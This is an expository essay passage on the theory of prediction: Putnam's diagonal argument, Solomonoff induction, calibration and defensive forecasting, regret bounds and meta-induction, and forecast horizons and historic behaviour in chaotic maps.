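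The alternating record, 010101 and so on, defeats Laplace's rule. We build it by writing 1 whenever the rule gives a 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. Before the first entry the probability is 1/2, so we write 0. It is then 1/3, so we write 1. After 01 it is 2/4, so we write 0, and after 010 it is 2/5, so we write 1. The pattern is simple, but the rule only counts 1s and ignores their order, so after a million entries it still gives the next one a probability of about one half. It does slightly worse than a fair coin, giving the first 20 entries a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million, against 1 in 1,048,576 for the coin.

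We can easily repair the rule for this case by keeping two counts, one of what has followed a 0 and one of what has followed a 1, and applying Laplace's formula to each. The new predictor soon predicts alternation. But applying the four steps to it gives 001 followed by 0011 repeated for ever, which is nearly as obvious a pattern. A predictor that looks back two entries would come to predict this record, but the same steps would then produce another record that it fails to predict.

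Carnap complained that Putnam was asking for too much. One of Putnam's examples was a law that gives a special colour to the objects at prime-numbered positions, and Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted to consider only laws where each entry depends on a fixed number of entries just before it. His objection to the prime-number law is fair, but the two records above obey laws of the kind he allowed. For more sophisticated predictors, the defeating record may well be one that no physicist would expect to meet. The proof guarantees only that the record's rule is slightly longer than the predictor's program.

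Putnam believed that scientists escape the problem because they propose theories. They can always use the earliest proposed theory that fits the data, and if anyone ever proposes the true rule, they will eventually settle on it for good. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Sterkenburg objects that this moves the difficulty to the source of the theories. If an algorithm supplies them, the whole procedure is computable, so it fails on some record that follows a rule. If human creativity supplies them, the method succeeds everywhere only if scientists can do something no algorithm can, and Putnam gave no evidence that they can.

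### Solomonoff's mixture

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, one of the inventors of the shortest-program measure of complexity, proposed combining all predictors instead of choosing one. His mixture includes all the *computable probability laws*, meaning those for which an algorithm can calculate the probability of each next entry from the entries so far. A rule that produces a record counts as a law that gives each correct entry a probability of 100%. Every law starts with a weight greater than zero, and simpler laws start with larger weights. The mixture's forecast is the weighted average of all the laws' forecasts. After each entry, the method multiplies each law's weight by the probability that law gave to the entry, then rescales all the weights to add up to one.

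Suppose there are only two laws, a fair coin and strict alternation beginning with 0. The coin has a starting weight of 999 in 1,000, and alternation has 1 in 1,000. Alternation gives the record 0101010101 a probability of 1, while the coin gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024. After those ten entries, the two laws have almost equal weights, and the mixture gives the next entry a 75% chance of being 0. After 20 alternating entries, alternation has 99.9% of the weight.

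A short calculation shows why the mixture succeeds on any record that has a rule. Suppose the rule starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000. The probability that the mixture gives to the record so far never falls below 1 in 1,000, because the rule alone contributes that much. Whenever the mixture gives the actual entry a probability of one half or less, the probability of the record so far falls by at least half. Ten halvings would take it to 1 in 1,024, so this can happen at most nine times, however long the record is. In Hutter's version, a law whose shortest program is *K* bits long has a weight of 1 in 2<sup>*K*</sup>. On a record with a 100-bit rule, the mixture can therefore give the actual entry a probability of one half or less at most 100 times.

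If the record comes from a law of chance, the mixture's forecasts converge with probability one to the true probabilities. For fair coin tosses they approach 50%, the best possible forecast. Hutter shows that the expected total of the squared differences between the forecast and true probabilities is at most about 0.69*K* over the whole endless record.

Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the proof requires only that the true law has some positive weight, so eventual success does not depend on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. The weights do affect how long success takes. They also depend on the programming language, and Hutter accepts that forecasts from short records can be arbitrary for this reason. He suggests lengthening the record by adding everything scientists already know.

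### The price of universality

Solomonoff's mixture does not contradict Putnam's proof, because it fails his condition that an algorithm can calculate the predictor's probabilities. If an algorithm could calculate the mixture, Putnam's four steps would produce a record that has a rule and on which the mixture never gives the actual entry a probability above one half. This contradicts the fact that, on any record with a rule, the mixture gives the actual entry one half or less only finitely many times. To build the mixture, someone would have to sort the programs that always deliver a probability from those that get stuck. No algorithm can do this, which is also why Cantor's recipe is not a rule.

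Solomonoff also described a version that avoids the sorting, and Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made it rigorous around 1970. We feed fair coin tosses into a general-purpose computer as if they were a program, and ask how likely the output is to begin with a given string. Programs that get stuck can stay in, because they just stop contributing. An algorithm can estimate each string's probability by running more and more programs for longer and longer. The estimate rises towards the true value without ever exceeding it, but nobody knows how far it still has to rise. Mathematicians call a quantity that can be approximated this way *semi-computable*. Levin's mixture includes all the semi-computable laws and is semi-computable itself, so at first sight it escapes Putnam's argument.

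Sterkenburg shows in both papers that it doesn't, because a forecast is a ratio of two probabilities. The probability that the next entry is a 1 equals the probability of the record so far followed by a 1, divided by the probability of the record so far. The algorithm's estimates of both probabilities rise as it runs. A rising numerator raises the ratio and a rising denominator lowers it, so the estimate of the forecast can move either way.

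A second diagonal argument proves that no algorithm can approach the mixture's forecasts from below. Suppose one could. Then whenever the forecast for a 1 was above one half, running the algorithm would eventually show this. We could start a record with 1s and search for a point where the mixture gives another 1 a probability above one half. Such a point must exist because a record of nothing but 1s has a rule, and the mixture learns it. We write a 0 there, then add more 1s until the algorithm finds another such point, which must also exist because 1s with a single 0 among them have a rule. Repeating this gives a record that has a rule, since we can compute it, but on which the mixture infinitely often gives a 1 a probability above one half when the next digit is 0. The mixture can make that error only finitely often on a record with a rule, so the supposed algorithm can't exist.

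The remaining option is an algorithm whose estimates of a forecast eventually settle on the right value, but with no sign of when they have done so. A forecaster who needs an answer today must stop the algorithm and use its current estimate. If the decision to stop also follows an algorithm, the forecaster is using a computable predictor, which fails on some record that follows a rule. Sterkenburg also considers widening the class of possible predictors to include every method whose estimates eventually settle, but a version of Putnam's original argument shows that this larger class has no universal member either.

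Hutter regards the mixture as a "gold standard" that practical methods can approximate, and mentions ordinary file-compression programs as one rough approximation. However, any approximation that runs on a computer loses the guarantee that made the mixture attractive. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Neth argues that two common defences of the mixture therefore conflict. One is that the choice of programming language doesn't matter, because mixtures based on different languages come to agree in the long run. The other is that the mixture's incomputability doesn't matter, because we can approximate it. But approximations based on different languages need not come to agree.

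### Universes that no algorithm could generate

A reasoner who had the mixture would still not succeed in every world. Putnam's four steps also work on the mixture, except that the record they produce in this case has no rule. If our universe had that record, the mixture would never predict it better than a coin toss.

The mixture does not always fail when a record follows no rule, as fair coin tosses show. It can even do well under some laws that no algorithm can calculate. Hutter points out that it does so when a coin's chance of landing heads is a number whose digits follow no rule, because the mixture includes Laplace's rule of succession, which can learn any fixed bias from the tosses. Whatever produces the record, the mixture predicts at least as well as any computable predictor, apart from a fixed amount of extra error.

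On a lawless record, any computable predictor's share of correct guesses keeps falling below 10% and rising above 90%, for the same reason that the share of 1s does. The predictor has long runs of success and long runs of failure, and no algorithm can reliably rule out another long failure.

Defenders of the mixture reply that we have no reason to worry about such universes. Hutter notes that the computable laws include all of today's valid theories of physics. According to *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), a physical system that no algorithm could simulate would overturn the Church-Turing thesis, the widely accepted principle that algorithms can calculate anything a mechanical procedure can. But the original thesis is about what people and machines can calculate by following instructions. It doesn't imply that nature is limited in the same way, and Sterkenburg considers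 that stronger thesis hard to evaluate. The stronger thesis may be true of our universe, but relying on it means making an assumption about the world, and the popular argument was supposed to work in every possible universe without one.

Another defence leaves nature unrestricted and limits only the predictors. In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued that we can't show that induction will succeed, but we may be able to show that it will succeed if any method does. The mixture seems to meet this standard, since no computable predictor can ever get more than a fixed amount ahead of it. But if only computable predictors are possible, the mixture is ruled out too, because it is not computable.

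## Proofs of guaranteed forecasting success

No predictor gets the entries right in every world, but mathematicians have proved that some methods meet weaker standards on every possible record. These proofs are the strongest argument for claim (d), that a reasoner can find and use whatever patterns a universe has.

### Copying the last entry

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) begins with a modest standard. Before each entry in a sequence of 0s and 1s, a forecaster gives the probability that it will be a 1, and at the end we compare the average forecast with the share of 1s. The forecaster starts with 0 and keeps a running total of the outcomes minus the forecasts. If the total is above zero, the forecasts have been too low, so the next forecast is 1. Otherwise it is 0. After the first entry, this means always forecasting that the previous entry will repeat.

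The forecasts are then the record shifted by one place, with a 0 in front. After *T* entries, the sum of the forecasts and the sum of the outcomes differ only by the last entry, so the average forecast is within 1/*T* of the share of 1s. For every record, the gap after a thousand entries is at most a tenth of a percentage point.

On the alternating record 010101..., the method gets the first entry right and every later entry wrong. On the record of doubling blocks (1, 00, 1111 and so on), it makes only 20 mistakes in the first 1,048,575 entries. The guarantee holds in both cases, so it does not indicate whether the individual forecasts are accurate.

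A forecaster can meet some standards without looking at the record. Suppose the forecaster must name a temperature each day, and the actual temperature must stay below it on 90% of days. Naming 1,000 degrees on nine days out of ten and −1,000 degrees on the tenth meets the standard exactly.

### Calibration

A stricter standard groups the days by their forecast. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), called a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events given a forecast of 30% happen in the long run. Experts often fall far short of this. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's findings on ten-year forecasts that pundits made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a probability of 65%, but only 15% came true. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a probability of 70%, but only 12% came true.

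Dawid proved that people who derive all their forecasts from one consistent set of probabilities must expect to be calibrated. He doubted, but did not rule out, that some set of probabilities would keep a forecaster calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none does. Oakes imagined an opponent who controls the weather and reacts to each forecast, for example by making rain 80% likely when the forecast is 30%, and 30% likely when it is 70%. The chance of rain always differs from the forecast, so the frequency of rain does too.

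Dawid gave a simpler proof that involves no chance. The opponent writes the record that Putnam used to defeat computable predictors, with a 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and a 0 otherwise. As Belot points out, this record defeats even a very weak form of calibration, which sorts forecasts into just two groups, below one half and the rest. The first group then contains only 1s and the second only 0s.

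### Forecasts chosen at random

Dawid's opponent has to know which side of one half the forecast is on. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) therefore let the forecaster choose each forecast at random. The opponent may know the method, the probability of each possible forecast and all the earlier forecasts, but must choose the next entry in the record before seeing which forecast was drawn. They proved that the forecaster can then come as close to calibration as desired, whatever the record.

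Their 2011 survey gives a short proof for a forecaster who may use only whole percentages over a fixed number of days. If the opponent had to reveal a strategy in advance, including the odds of any random choices, the forecaster could work out the chance of a 1 each day, round it and almost certainly end up nearly calibrated. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that when both sides in such a game may choose at random, the average result is the same whichever side reveals its strategy first. So the forecaster has a random strategy that does just as well without knowing anything about the opponent.

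This proof doesn't show how to find the strategy. Foster published a direct method in 1999, and Perdomo and Recht use its main trick for a related problem. In a simple version, the forecaster uses only the forecasts 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. A forecast of 35% counts as correct if it rains on 30% to 40% of the days that get it. The forecaster keeps a tally for each forecast and uses any forecast that is correct so far or still unused. If there are none, every tally is either too wet or too dry. The 5% tally can't be too dry, because that would mean rain on fewer than 0% of its days, and the 95% tally can't be too wet. So somewhere between them, a tally that is too wet must be next to one that is too dry.

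Suppose the ranges for the 35% and 45% forecasts meet at 40%. Days forecast at 35% have had 6 more rainy days than a frequency of 40% would give, and days forecast at 45% have had 3 fewer. The forecaster now says 35% with probability one third and 45% with probability two thirds. If it rains, a 35% forecast raises the error of 6 to 6.6, and a 45% forecast lowers the error of 3 to 2.4. If it stays dry, a 35% forecast lowers the 6 to 5.6, and a 45% forecast raises the 3 to 3.4. The sum of the squared errors starts at 45 and rises on average by only 0.36 if it rains and 0.16 if it doesn't.

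The forecaster can always choose odds so that the sum of the squares rises by less than 1 a day on average. After a million days the sum is therefore less than a million on average, so a typical error is at most about a thousand days, or a tenth of a percent of the million. Narrower ranges make the forecasts more precise, but the method then takes longer to work.

The method's one assumption about the world is that the outcome does not depend on the forecaster's random choice. This is reasonable for rain, but a published forecast of a bank run may help cause one. In a deterministic universe, the forecaster's dice rolls are predetermined, as the weather is, and it is logically possible that the two always match in the way that makes the forecasts as bad as possible.

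### Defensive forecasting

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) gives a method that needs no dice. It tests the forecasts by betting, as in Ville's definition of randomness. Before each entry, an imaginary sceptic announces how many tickets they would buy or sell at each possible forecast. A ticket pays $1 if the entry is a 1, so at a forecast of 30% it costs 30 cents. The sceptic's order can't jump suddenly as the price changes.

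The forecaster looks at the sceptic's plan and chooses a forecast as follows:

- If the sceptic would buy at every price, the forecast is 100%. Tickets then cost a full dollar and can't make a profit.
- If the sceptic would sell at every price, the forecast is 0%, and the sceptic has to give tickets away.
- If the sceptic would buy at some prices and sell at others, there must be a price in between at which they would do neither, because the order has no jumps. The forecaster names that price.

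In each case the sceptic gains nothing, whatever the next entry is. If we design a sceptic who would grow rich against any badly calibrated forecaster, then a forecaster who defends against this sceptic is calibrated on every record.

Dawid's record does not contradict this. To profit from it, a sceptic would have to switch abruptly from buying at any price below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or more. Against that record, the defensive forecasts get closer and closer to 50%. The entry is 1 when the forecast is slightly below 50% and 0 when it is slightly above, and nobody who reads the forecasts with limited precision could tell these cases apart.

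*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) showed that the randomized method follows from the deterministic one if the jumps in the sceptic's bets are smoothed out, and that a tiny amount of randomness is enough. Vovk credited the basic theorem to Levin, who had stated it in different terms in 1976. But the forecasts have to become ever more precise. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) proved that if the possible forecasts stay a fixed distance apart, then for some sequence of outcomes the calibration error keeps returning to at least a quarter of that distance. If the forecasts are whole percentages, that is a quarter of a percentage point.

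Vovk and colleagues also tested a defensive method on a computer. On 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as those from Laplace's rule of succession, which tracks the share of 1s so far. They then added 1,000 0s followed by 1,000 1s. Laplace's rule gives every past entry the same weight, so its forecast fell only to about 25% by the end of the 0s. The defensive forecasts dropped towards zero fairly quickly and rose again when the 1s began, although they stayed near 50% for a while.

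### Checks that look for patterns

Sorting days by forecast can miss obvious patterns. Foster and Vohra's survey gives the example of the record 00110011..., on which a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated. It is even calibrated on the odd-numbered and even-numbered entries separately. But the entry after 00 is always 1, so the forecast fails on those entries.

A *checking rule*, such as "Check the entries that follow 00", picks out entries on the basis of earlier ones. In 2003 Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that for any finite or infinite list of checking rules, some randomizing forecaster is calibrated on the entries that each rule picks, whatever the record. A single list can include every checking rule that an algorithm can carry out. So there is a forecaster whose forecasts will never show a lasting fault under any such rule, which sounds very close to claim (d).

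However, no algorithm can be that forecaster. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (V'yugin, 2008) describes a procedure that uses coin tosses to produce a record. It returns again and again to each possible forecasting program and adds entries that the program is unlikely to predict. With probability as close to 1 as we like, the resulting record makes all these programs fail. For every randomizing forecaster whose odds an algorithm can calculate, some computable checking rule then picks out entries on which the calibration error keeps returning to at least one sixteenth, or about six percentage points.

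The two results are compatible because Sandroni and his colleagues fix the list of checks before finding a forecaster that passes them all, while V'yugin starts with a forecaster and finds a check that it fails. We could add that check to the list and build a new forecaster that passes it, but the new one would fail a different check. To pass every computable check, a forecaster would need a complete list of the checking rules that always give an answer, and no algorithm can produce that list.

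Similarly, on a lawless record, a defensive forecaster run by an algorithm passes all the checks it was built for. But its forecasts together define a computable probability law, and a lawless record fails at least one test for each such law.

### Calibration without skill

A forecaster who always gives the base rate, the overall frequency of an event, is calibrated but never distinguishes one day from another. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, use a standard way of separating these two qualities. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. It is the sum of two parts. The calibration part measures how far each forecast is from the frequency of 1s among the entries that got it. The refinement part measures how mixed those entries are, and it is zero if every group contains only 0s or only 1s. On the alternating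 record, the long-run scores are:

| Forecasts | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10% before each 0, 90% before each 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| the previous entry repeated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the correct entry every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forecaster in the second row is badly calibrated, since events given a 10% chance never happen, but is far more useful than the perfectly calibrated one in the first row. The forecaster who repeats the previous entry has the worst possible score, yet reversing those forecasts gives the right answer every time.

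Foster and Hart had earlier shown how to make such corrections automatically, with a technique they call "calibeating". The simplest version replaces each forecast with the frequency of 1s so far among the entries that got the same forecast. This soon turns the second and third forecasters into nearly perfect ones, but it does nothing for the first. Anyone who keeps good records can therefore remove calibration errors, whatever the world is like, but records can't guarantee good refinement, which requires forecasts that already separate the 1s from the 0s.

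Calibration still has some practical value. Foster and Hart prove that it is equivalent to a guarantee about decisions. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the forecast makes it worthwhile. If the forecasts are calibrated, then in the long run this person could not have done better by changing their choice on all the days with the same forecast, however much they mind getting wet or carrying the umbrella. But if it rains every second day and the forecast is always 50%, they will carry an umbrella every day or never, while someone who knows the pattern will carry it only when it rains.

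### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that no test, whether of calibration or anything else, can identify forecasters who know something if it meets two reasonable conditions. The test must reach a verdict after a fixed number of days, and it must be very likely to pass anyone who gives the true probabilities, whatever they are. For every such test, someone with no knowledge of the subject can use a random method that is just as likely to pass, whatever the outcomes.

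The proof uses the minimax theorem again. If the opponent had to reveal the true probabilities in advance, the forecaster could just announce them and would probably pass. The theorem implies that the forecaster can do as well without knowing them. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of all the tests the examiner might use.

Foster and Vohra's survey describes several ways around the result, each with a drawback. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni found a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. It can reject a forecaster after finitely many days, though this may take an extremely long time, and it never finally approves one. It also uses the forecasts that the person would have made if events had gone differently. An ignorant forecaster can pass a test of this kind that uses only the forecasts actually made.

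Lance Fortnow and Vohra based a test on limits to computing power. The record spells out a large number followed by its factors, and forecasters fail unless they give the correct factors a high probability. Ignorant forecasters can pass only if they can factor large numbers, and no fast general method for doing this on ordinary computers is publicly known.

Another approach compares forecasters with one another. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one. But Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can all invent forecasts that pass a comparative test. Passing such a test is therefore evidence of knowledge only if we already have reason to think that someone in the group has it.

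### Keeping up with the best method

A guarantee can also compare a predictor with its rivals. *Regret* is how much worse a predictor has done than a stated rival on the same record. Suppose we can consult 1,000 forecasting methods and don't know which is best. Perdomo and Recht describe a way of combining them whose total squared error never exceeds that of the best method by more than half the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 3.5. A forecaster who always says 50% accumulates that much squared error in 14 entries. The limit holds for every record, however long.

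The combination starts by giving every method equal weight. After each entry, each method loses weight according to its error, so a method that gave a 0% chance to something that happened keeps only about 14% of its weight. The combination's next forecast is the one that leaves its standing against the weighted methods the same whether the next entry is 0 or 1.

Solomonoff's mixture has the same kind of guarantee, with a different measure of error. Sterkenburg explains that the guarantee also holds for a mixture of any other list of methods. With 1,000 equally weighted methods, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the best method by no more than the loss from guessing ten coin tosses. Solomonoff's full mixture is not computable, but an algorithm can easily combine 1,000 methods that it can run.

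The guarantee holds only if the combined forecaster can give forecasts between 0 and 1 or choose at random. Suppose instead that it must guess exactly 0 or 1 by a fixed rule, and that it combines just two methods, "always 0" and "always 1". If every outcome is the opposite of its guess, the forecaster is always wrong, while one of the two methods is right at least half the time.

### Reichenbach and meta-induction

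Regret bounds give new support to Reichenbach's idea that induction will succeed if any method does. He applied the idea to estimating long-run frequencies, for which he recommended the *straight rule* of using the frequency observed so far as the estimate. If the observed frequency settles down to a fixed value, the estimates will eventually be as close to that value as we like. If it never settles down, no method can find a long-run frequency, so we lose nothing by using the straight rule.

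Sterkenburg notes that this argument did not convince philosophers in the end. One difficulty is that other rules share the straight rule's advantage. Someone could answer "90%" for the first million entries, whatever they are, and use the straight rule after that. This rule also finds every long-run frequency that exists, so Reichenbach's argument gives no reason to avoid it. The straight rule can also miss other kinds of success. Like Laplace's rule, it ignores the order of the entries, so it never learns to predict the alternating record.

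Schurz, who had criticized Wolpert's equal weighting of all records, built a stronger argument on regret bounds. He calls his method *meta-induction* because it applies induction to forecasting methods instead of events. A meta-inductivist tracks how well every available method has done and gives more weight to the successful ones. The first step of the argument is a mathematical proof that in the long run meta-induction does almost as well as the best available method on any record. The second step is the observation that methods that learn from past events have so far done better than rivals such as fortune-telling, so a meta-inductivist should use them now. Schurz argues that this avoids Hume's circle because the first step does not assume that the future will resemble the past.

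The main objection is that matching the best available method is worth nothing if all the methods fail, and the regret bound shows that this can happen to any group of methods. For a combination of 1,000 methods, one can construct a record in which every entry goes against the combination's forecast, as in Dawid's proof. The combination's squared error is then at least 0.25 on every entry. Its total error is never more than 3.5 above the best method's, so over a long record the best method must also average almost 0.25 or more, which is at best barely better than always saying 50%. If an algorithm can run all the methods, it can also generate this record, so the record follows a rule.

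The bound also doesn't justify any particular forecast, because it only limits the total error so far. Suppose two methods start with equal weights. One always predicts 1, and the other predicts 1 for the first million entries and 0 after that, like a believer in grue emeralds. If the first million entries are all 1s, the weights stay equal, so the combination gives the next entry a 50% chance of being a 1. Its total loss will be very small whatever that entry is. To make it favour the simpler method, we would have to give that method more weight at the start, and the bound provides no reason to do so.

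Defenders reply that meta-induction was never claimed to guarantee success. People have to choose some method, and meta-induction will do nearly as well as the best one available if any works, and only slightly worse than the others if they all fail. This is a good reason to prefer it to sticking with a single method for a long series of forecasts. It is a weaker reason for a single important decision, where the same small loss may be everything at stake. The reply does not support the popular argument that prediction is possible in every universe. Perdomo and Recht make the same point about regret bounds in general: nobody can guarantee in advance that the methods used for comparison will be any good.

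## The mathematics of deterministic chaos

The guarantees about calibration and regret hold whatever produces the record, even if the forecaster starts out knowing nothing about it. Suppose instead that one exact rule determines everything that happens, and that the forecaster knows the rule. Even then, for some very simple rules, forecasts stop being useful after a few dozen steps.

### The doubling map

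The *doubling map* is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part of the result. Applying it repeatedly to 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Starting from 0.301 gives 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816, 0.632, 0.264, 0.528 and 0.056. The starting numbers differ by 0.001, and the gap doubles at each of the first seven steps. By the eighth, one sequence is near the top of the range and the other is near the bottom.

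The reason is easier to see in binary, where 0.101 means one half, no quarters and one eighth. Doubling moves every digit one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimals, and dropping the whole part then deletes the leading digit. So 0.1011001 becomes 0.011001, then 0.11001. Each step removes one known digit, so a forecaster who knows only the first 20 digits of the starting number knows nothing about where it will be after 20 steps.

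We can turn the doubling map into a record by writing 0 whenever the number is below one half and 1 otherwise. The record is then the binary digits of the starting number. Starting at 1/3 gives the alternating record 0101..., because doubling takes 1/3 to 2/3 and then back to 1/3. If the digits of the starting number came from coin tosses, the record matches those tosses. Every record, including the lawless ones, comes from some starting number, except those that end in an endless run of 1s.

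A deterministic universe can have a record that no algorithm could produce, so determinism does not imply claim (b), that every record has a rule that produces it. The doubling map is a finite rule, but its record also depends on the starting number, and the digits of most numbers follow no rule. Knowing the map does not shorten the forecaster's work either, because predicting a million entries requires knowing a million binary digits of the starting number, and these digits are the entries.

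### The logistic map

The *logistic map*, which replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*), may look less like a trick with digits than the doubling map, because it has no cutting and follows a smooth curve. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) uses it as a simple model of fish in a pond, where *x* is the population as a share of the most the pond can hold and each step is a week. A small population nearly quadruples in a week, while one near the maximum collapses. A pond that is 30% full will be 84% full a week later, then about 54%, 99% and 2% full in the following weeks.

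This map is the doubling map after a change of variable. We can write *x* as sin²(π*y*), where *y* is between 0 and 1. Then 1 − *x* is cos²(π*y*), and the next value is 4 sin²(π*y*) cos²(π*y*). Since 2 sin *a* cos *a* equals sin 2*a*, this is sin²(2π*y*). One step of the logistic map therefore doubles *y*, and dropping the whole part of 2*y* makes no difference because sin²(π*y*) repeats each time *y* increases by 1. As before, each week uses up one binary digit, in this case a digit of *y*.

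### The forecast horizon

The *Lyapunov exponent*, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, measures how fast small errors grow. If the exponent is λ, an initial error δ typically grows to δe<sup>λ*t*</sup> after *t* steps. Errors in the doubling map double at each step, so e<sup>λ</sup> is 2 and λ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

For other rules, how fast an error grows depends on where the system is. One step multiplies a small error by roughly the steepness of the rule's curve at that point, and λ is the long-run average of the logarithm of the steepness. The steepness of the logistic map ranges from 4 at the ends to zero in the middle. An error of 0.001 near *x* = 0 becomes almost 0.004, but an error of 0.01 at *x* = 0.5 shrinks to 0.0004. The logarithms again average ln 2, as the link with the doubling map implies.

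Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ. The forecast is useful until the time *T* when δe<sup>λ*T*</sup> equals Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives λ*T* = ln(Δ/δ), so the forecast horizon is

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If λ = ln 2, the starting value is known to within 10<sup>−15</sup> and the tolerated error is 0.1, then *T* is 32.2 divided by 0.693, or about 46 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately adds (ln 1000)/(ln 2), or about 10 steps.

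| Error in the starting value | Full steps before the error passes 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>−3</sup> | 6 |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 16 |
| 10<sup>−15</sup> | 46 |
| 10<sup>−18</sup> | 56 |
| 10<sup>−30</sup> | 96 |

The horizon grows only logarithmically as the initial error shrinks. To double a horizon of 46 steps, the forecaster has to reduce the initial error from 10<sup>−15</sup> to about 10<sup>−29</sup>. Tolerating a final error of 0.2 instead of 0.1 adds only one step. Still, better measurement can extend any horizon. The weather and the planets have horizons too, though of very different lengths.

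### Shares of time

A forecaster who knows the rule but not the exact start can give probabilities instead of a single value. Frigg and colleagues imagine this forecaster as an apprentice of Laplace's all-knowing intelligence. She takes many starting values consistent with her measurement, applies the rule to each, and counts how many end up in each part of the range. Her forecasts grow vaguer, but they remain as informative as her measurement allows. For the logistic map, they eventually stop changing, whatever the start, because the spread of values has reached the map's *invariant distribution*, which the rule leaves unchanged.

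The doubling map's invariant distribution is the uniform one, in which every interval has a probability equal to its length. To land between 0.2 and 0.4, a number must have been between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.6 and 0.7. These intervals have a total length of 0.2, the same as the interval from 0.2 to 0.4, so the probability doesn't change.

In the logistic map, the fish population as a fraction of capacity is sin²(π*y*), with *y* uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The population is below 10% of capacity when *y* is below 0.1024 or above 0.8976, which has a probability of about 20.5%. It is above 90% of capacity just as often, but between 45% and 55% only about 6.4% of the time.

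George Birkhoff's *ergodic theorem* of 1931 links these probabilities to a single history. If a rule leaves a probability distribution unchanged, then for almost every start, as measured by that distribution, the share of time spent in any region approaches a fixed value. Both maps are ergodic, meaning that this value is the same for almost every start. Nobody can forecast the pond a hundred weeks ahead from any realistic measurement, but the map can be used to calculate that over many years the pond will be below a tenth of capacity in about 20.5% of weeks.

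The theorem allows exceptions, such as 0.3, which never leads to a number below 0.2 under the doubling map. Landsman reviews work that describes the exceptions more precisely by replacing "almost every start" in such theorems with "every algorithmically random start". Any start whose shares don't settle as expected must then fail some computable test for randomness.

### Averages that never settle

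The mathematical physicist David Ruelle used the term *historic behaviour* for a history whose time averages never converge. In the doubling map, a starting point whose binary digits form the record of doubling blocks behaves this way, because the share of time it spends in the upper half equals the record's share of 1s, which never settles. *On Takens' Last Problem* (2016) explains the name by noting that such a history keeps information about its past. When averages converge, the early part of the history eventually stops affecting them.

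An orbit has historic behaviour if its time averages never settle to a limit. Birkhoff's theorem implies that, under the doubling map, a starting point chosen uniformly at random has probability zero of having historic behaviour. Floris Takens showed that almost all starting points nevertheless have historic behaviour in the sense of Baire category.

For some rules, historic behaviour occurs even when the start is chosen at random. The first examples came from maps that replace *x* with *rx*(1 − *x*), where *r* is a fixed number no greater than 4. Franz Hofbauer and Gerhard Keller proved in the 1990s that, for certain values of *r*, the running averages never settle for almost every start. *Emergence in dynamical systems* (Berger, 2026) describes an extreme version in which the running averages keep coming close to every statistical pattern the map allows. These patterns include staying at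 0 for ever and staying at a fixed point above 0.7. The share of time that *x* spends below 0.1 therefore keeps returning close to 100% and close to 0%, as the share of 1s does in a lawless record.

Mikhail Lyubich proved in 2002, however, that if *r* is chosen at random, the averages settle with probability 1. But Berger and Pierre-Antoine Guihéneuf found a set of values, which a random choice has some chance of hitting, where almost every value in the sense of category gives the extreme behaviour. Probability and category therefore give opposite answers about which rules are typical, as they do about records.

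In Rufus Bowen's example, a fluid flows in a plane, and a closed loop passes through two points where the fluid is at rest. A particle inside the loop spirals out towards it and slows down near each of these points in turn. It passes closer every time, so each visit lasts longer than the one before by a roughly constant factor, as the doubling blocks do. Every particle in a whole region behaves this way. But an arbitrarily small change to the flow can break the loop and end this behaviour.

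In 2008, Takens asked whether there is a persistent class of smooth systems in which the starting points with historic behaviour have positive probability. Mathematicians call this Takens' last problem. Kiriki and Soma (2015), in *Takens' last problem and existence of non-trivial wandering domains*, answered it in part for reversible rules that move points around a surface.

Kiriki and Soma studied rules with a saddle, a fixed point that other points approach along one curve and leave along another. Sometimes the two curves touch without crossing. Sheldon Newhouse had shown that near a rule with such a contact there can be a region of rules where small changes cannot remove contacts of this kind. Kiriki and Soma proved that any rule in such a region can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount to give a rule with a patch of starting points, of positive area, that all show historic behaviour.

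The patch shrinks as it moves and never overlaps its earlier positions. In stage *k*, it spends *k*² steps near one fixed point and either *zk*² or (*z* + 1)*k*² steps near another, where *z* is a fixed large number. It spends only about *k* steps elsewhere, too few to affect the averages. Kiriki and Soma choose between *z* and *z* + 1 in longer and longer runs of stages, so the share of time near the second point never settles. It keeps moving between *z*/(*z* + 1) and (*z* + 1)/(*z* + 2), which would be 90% and about 90.9% if *z* were 9.

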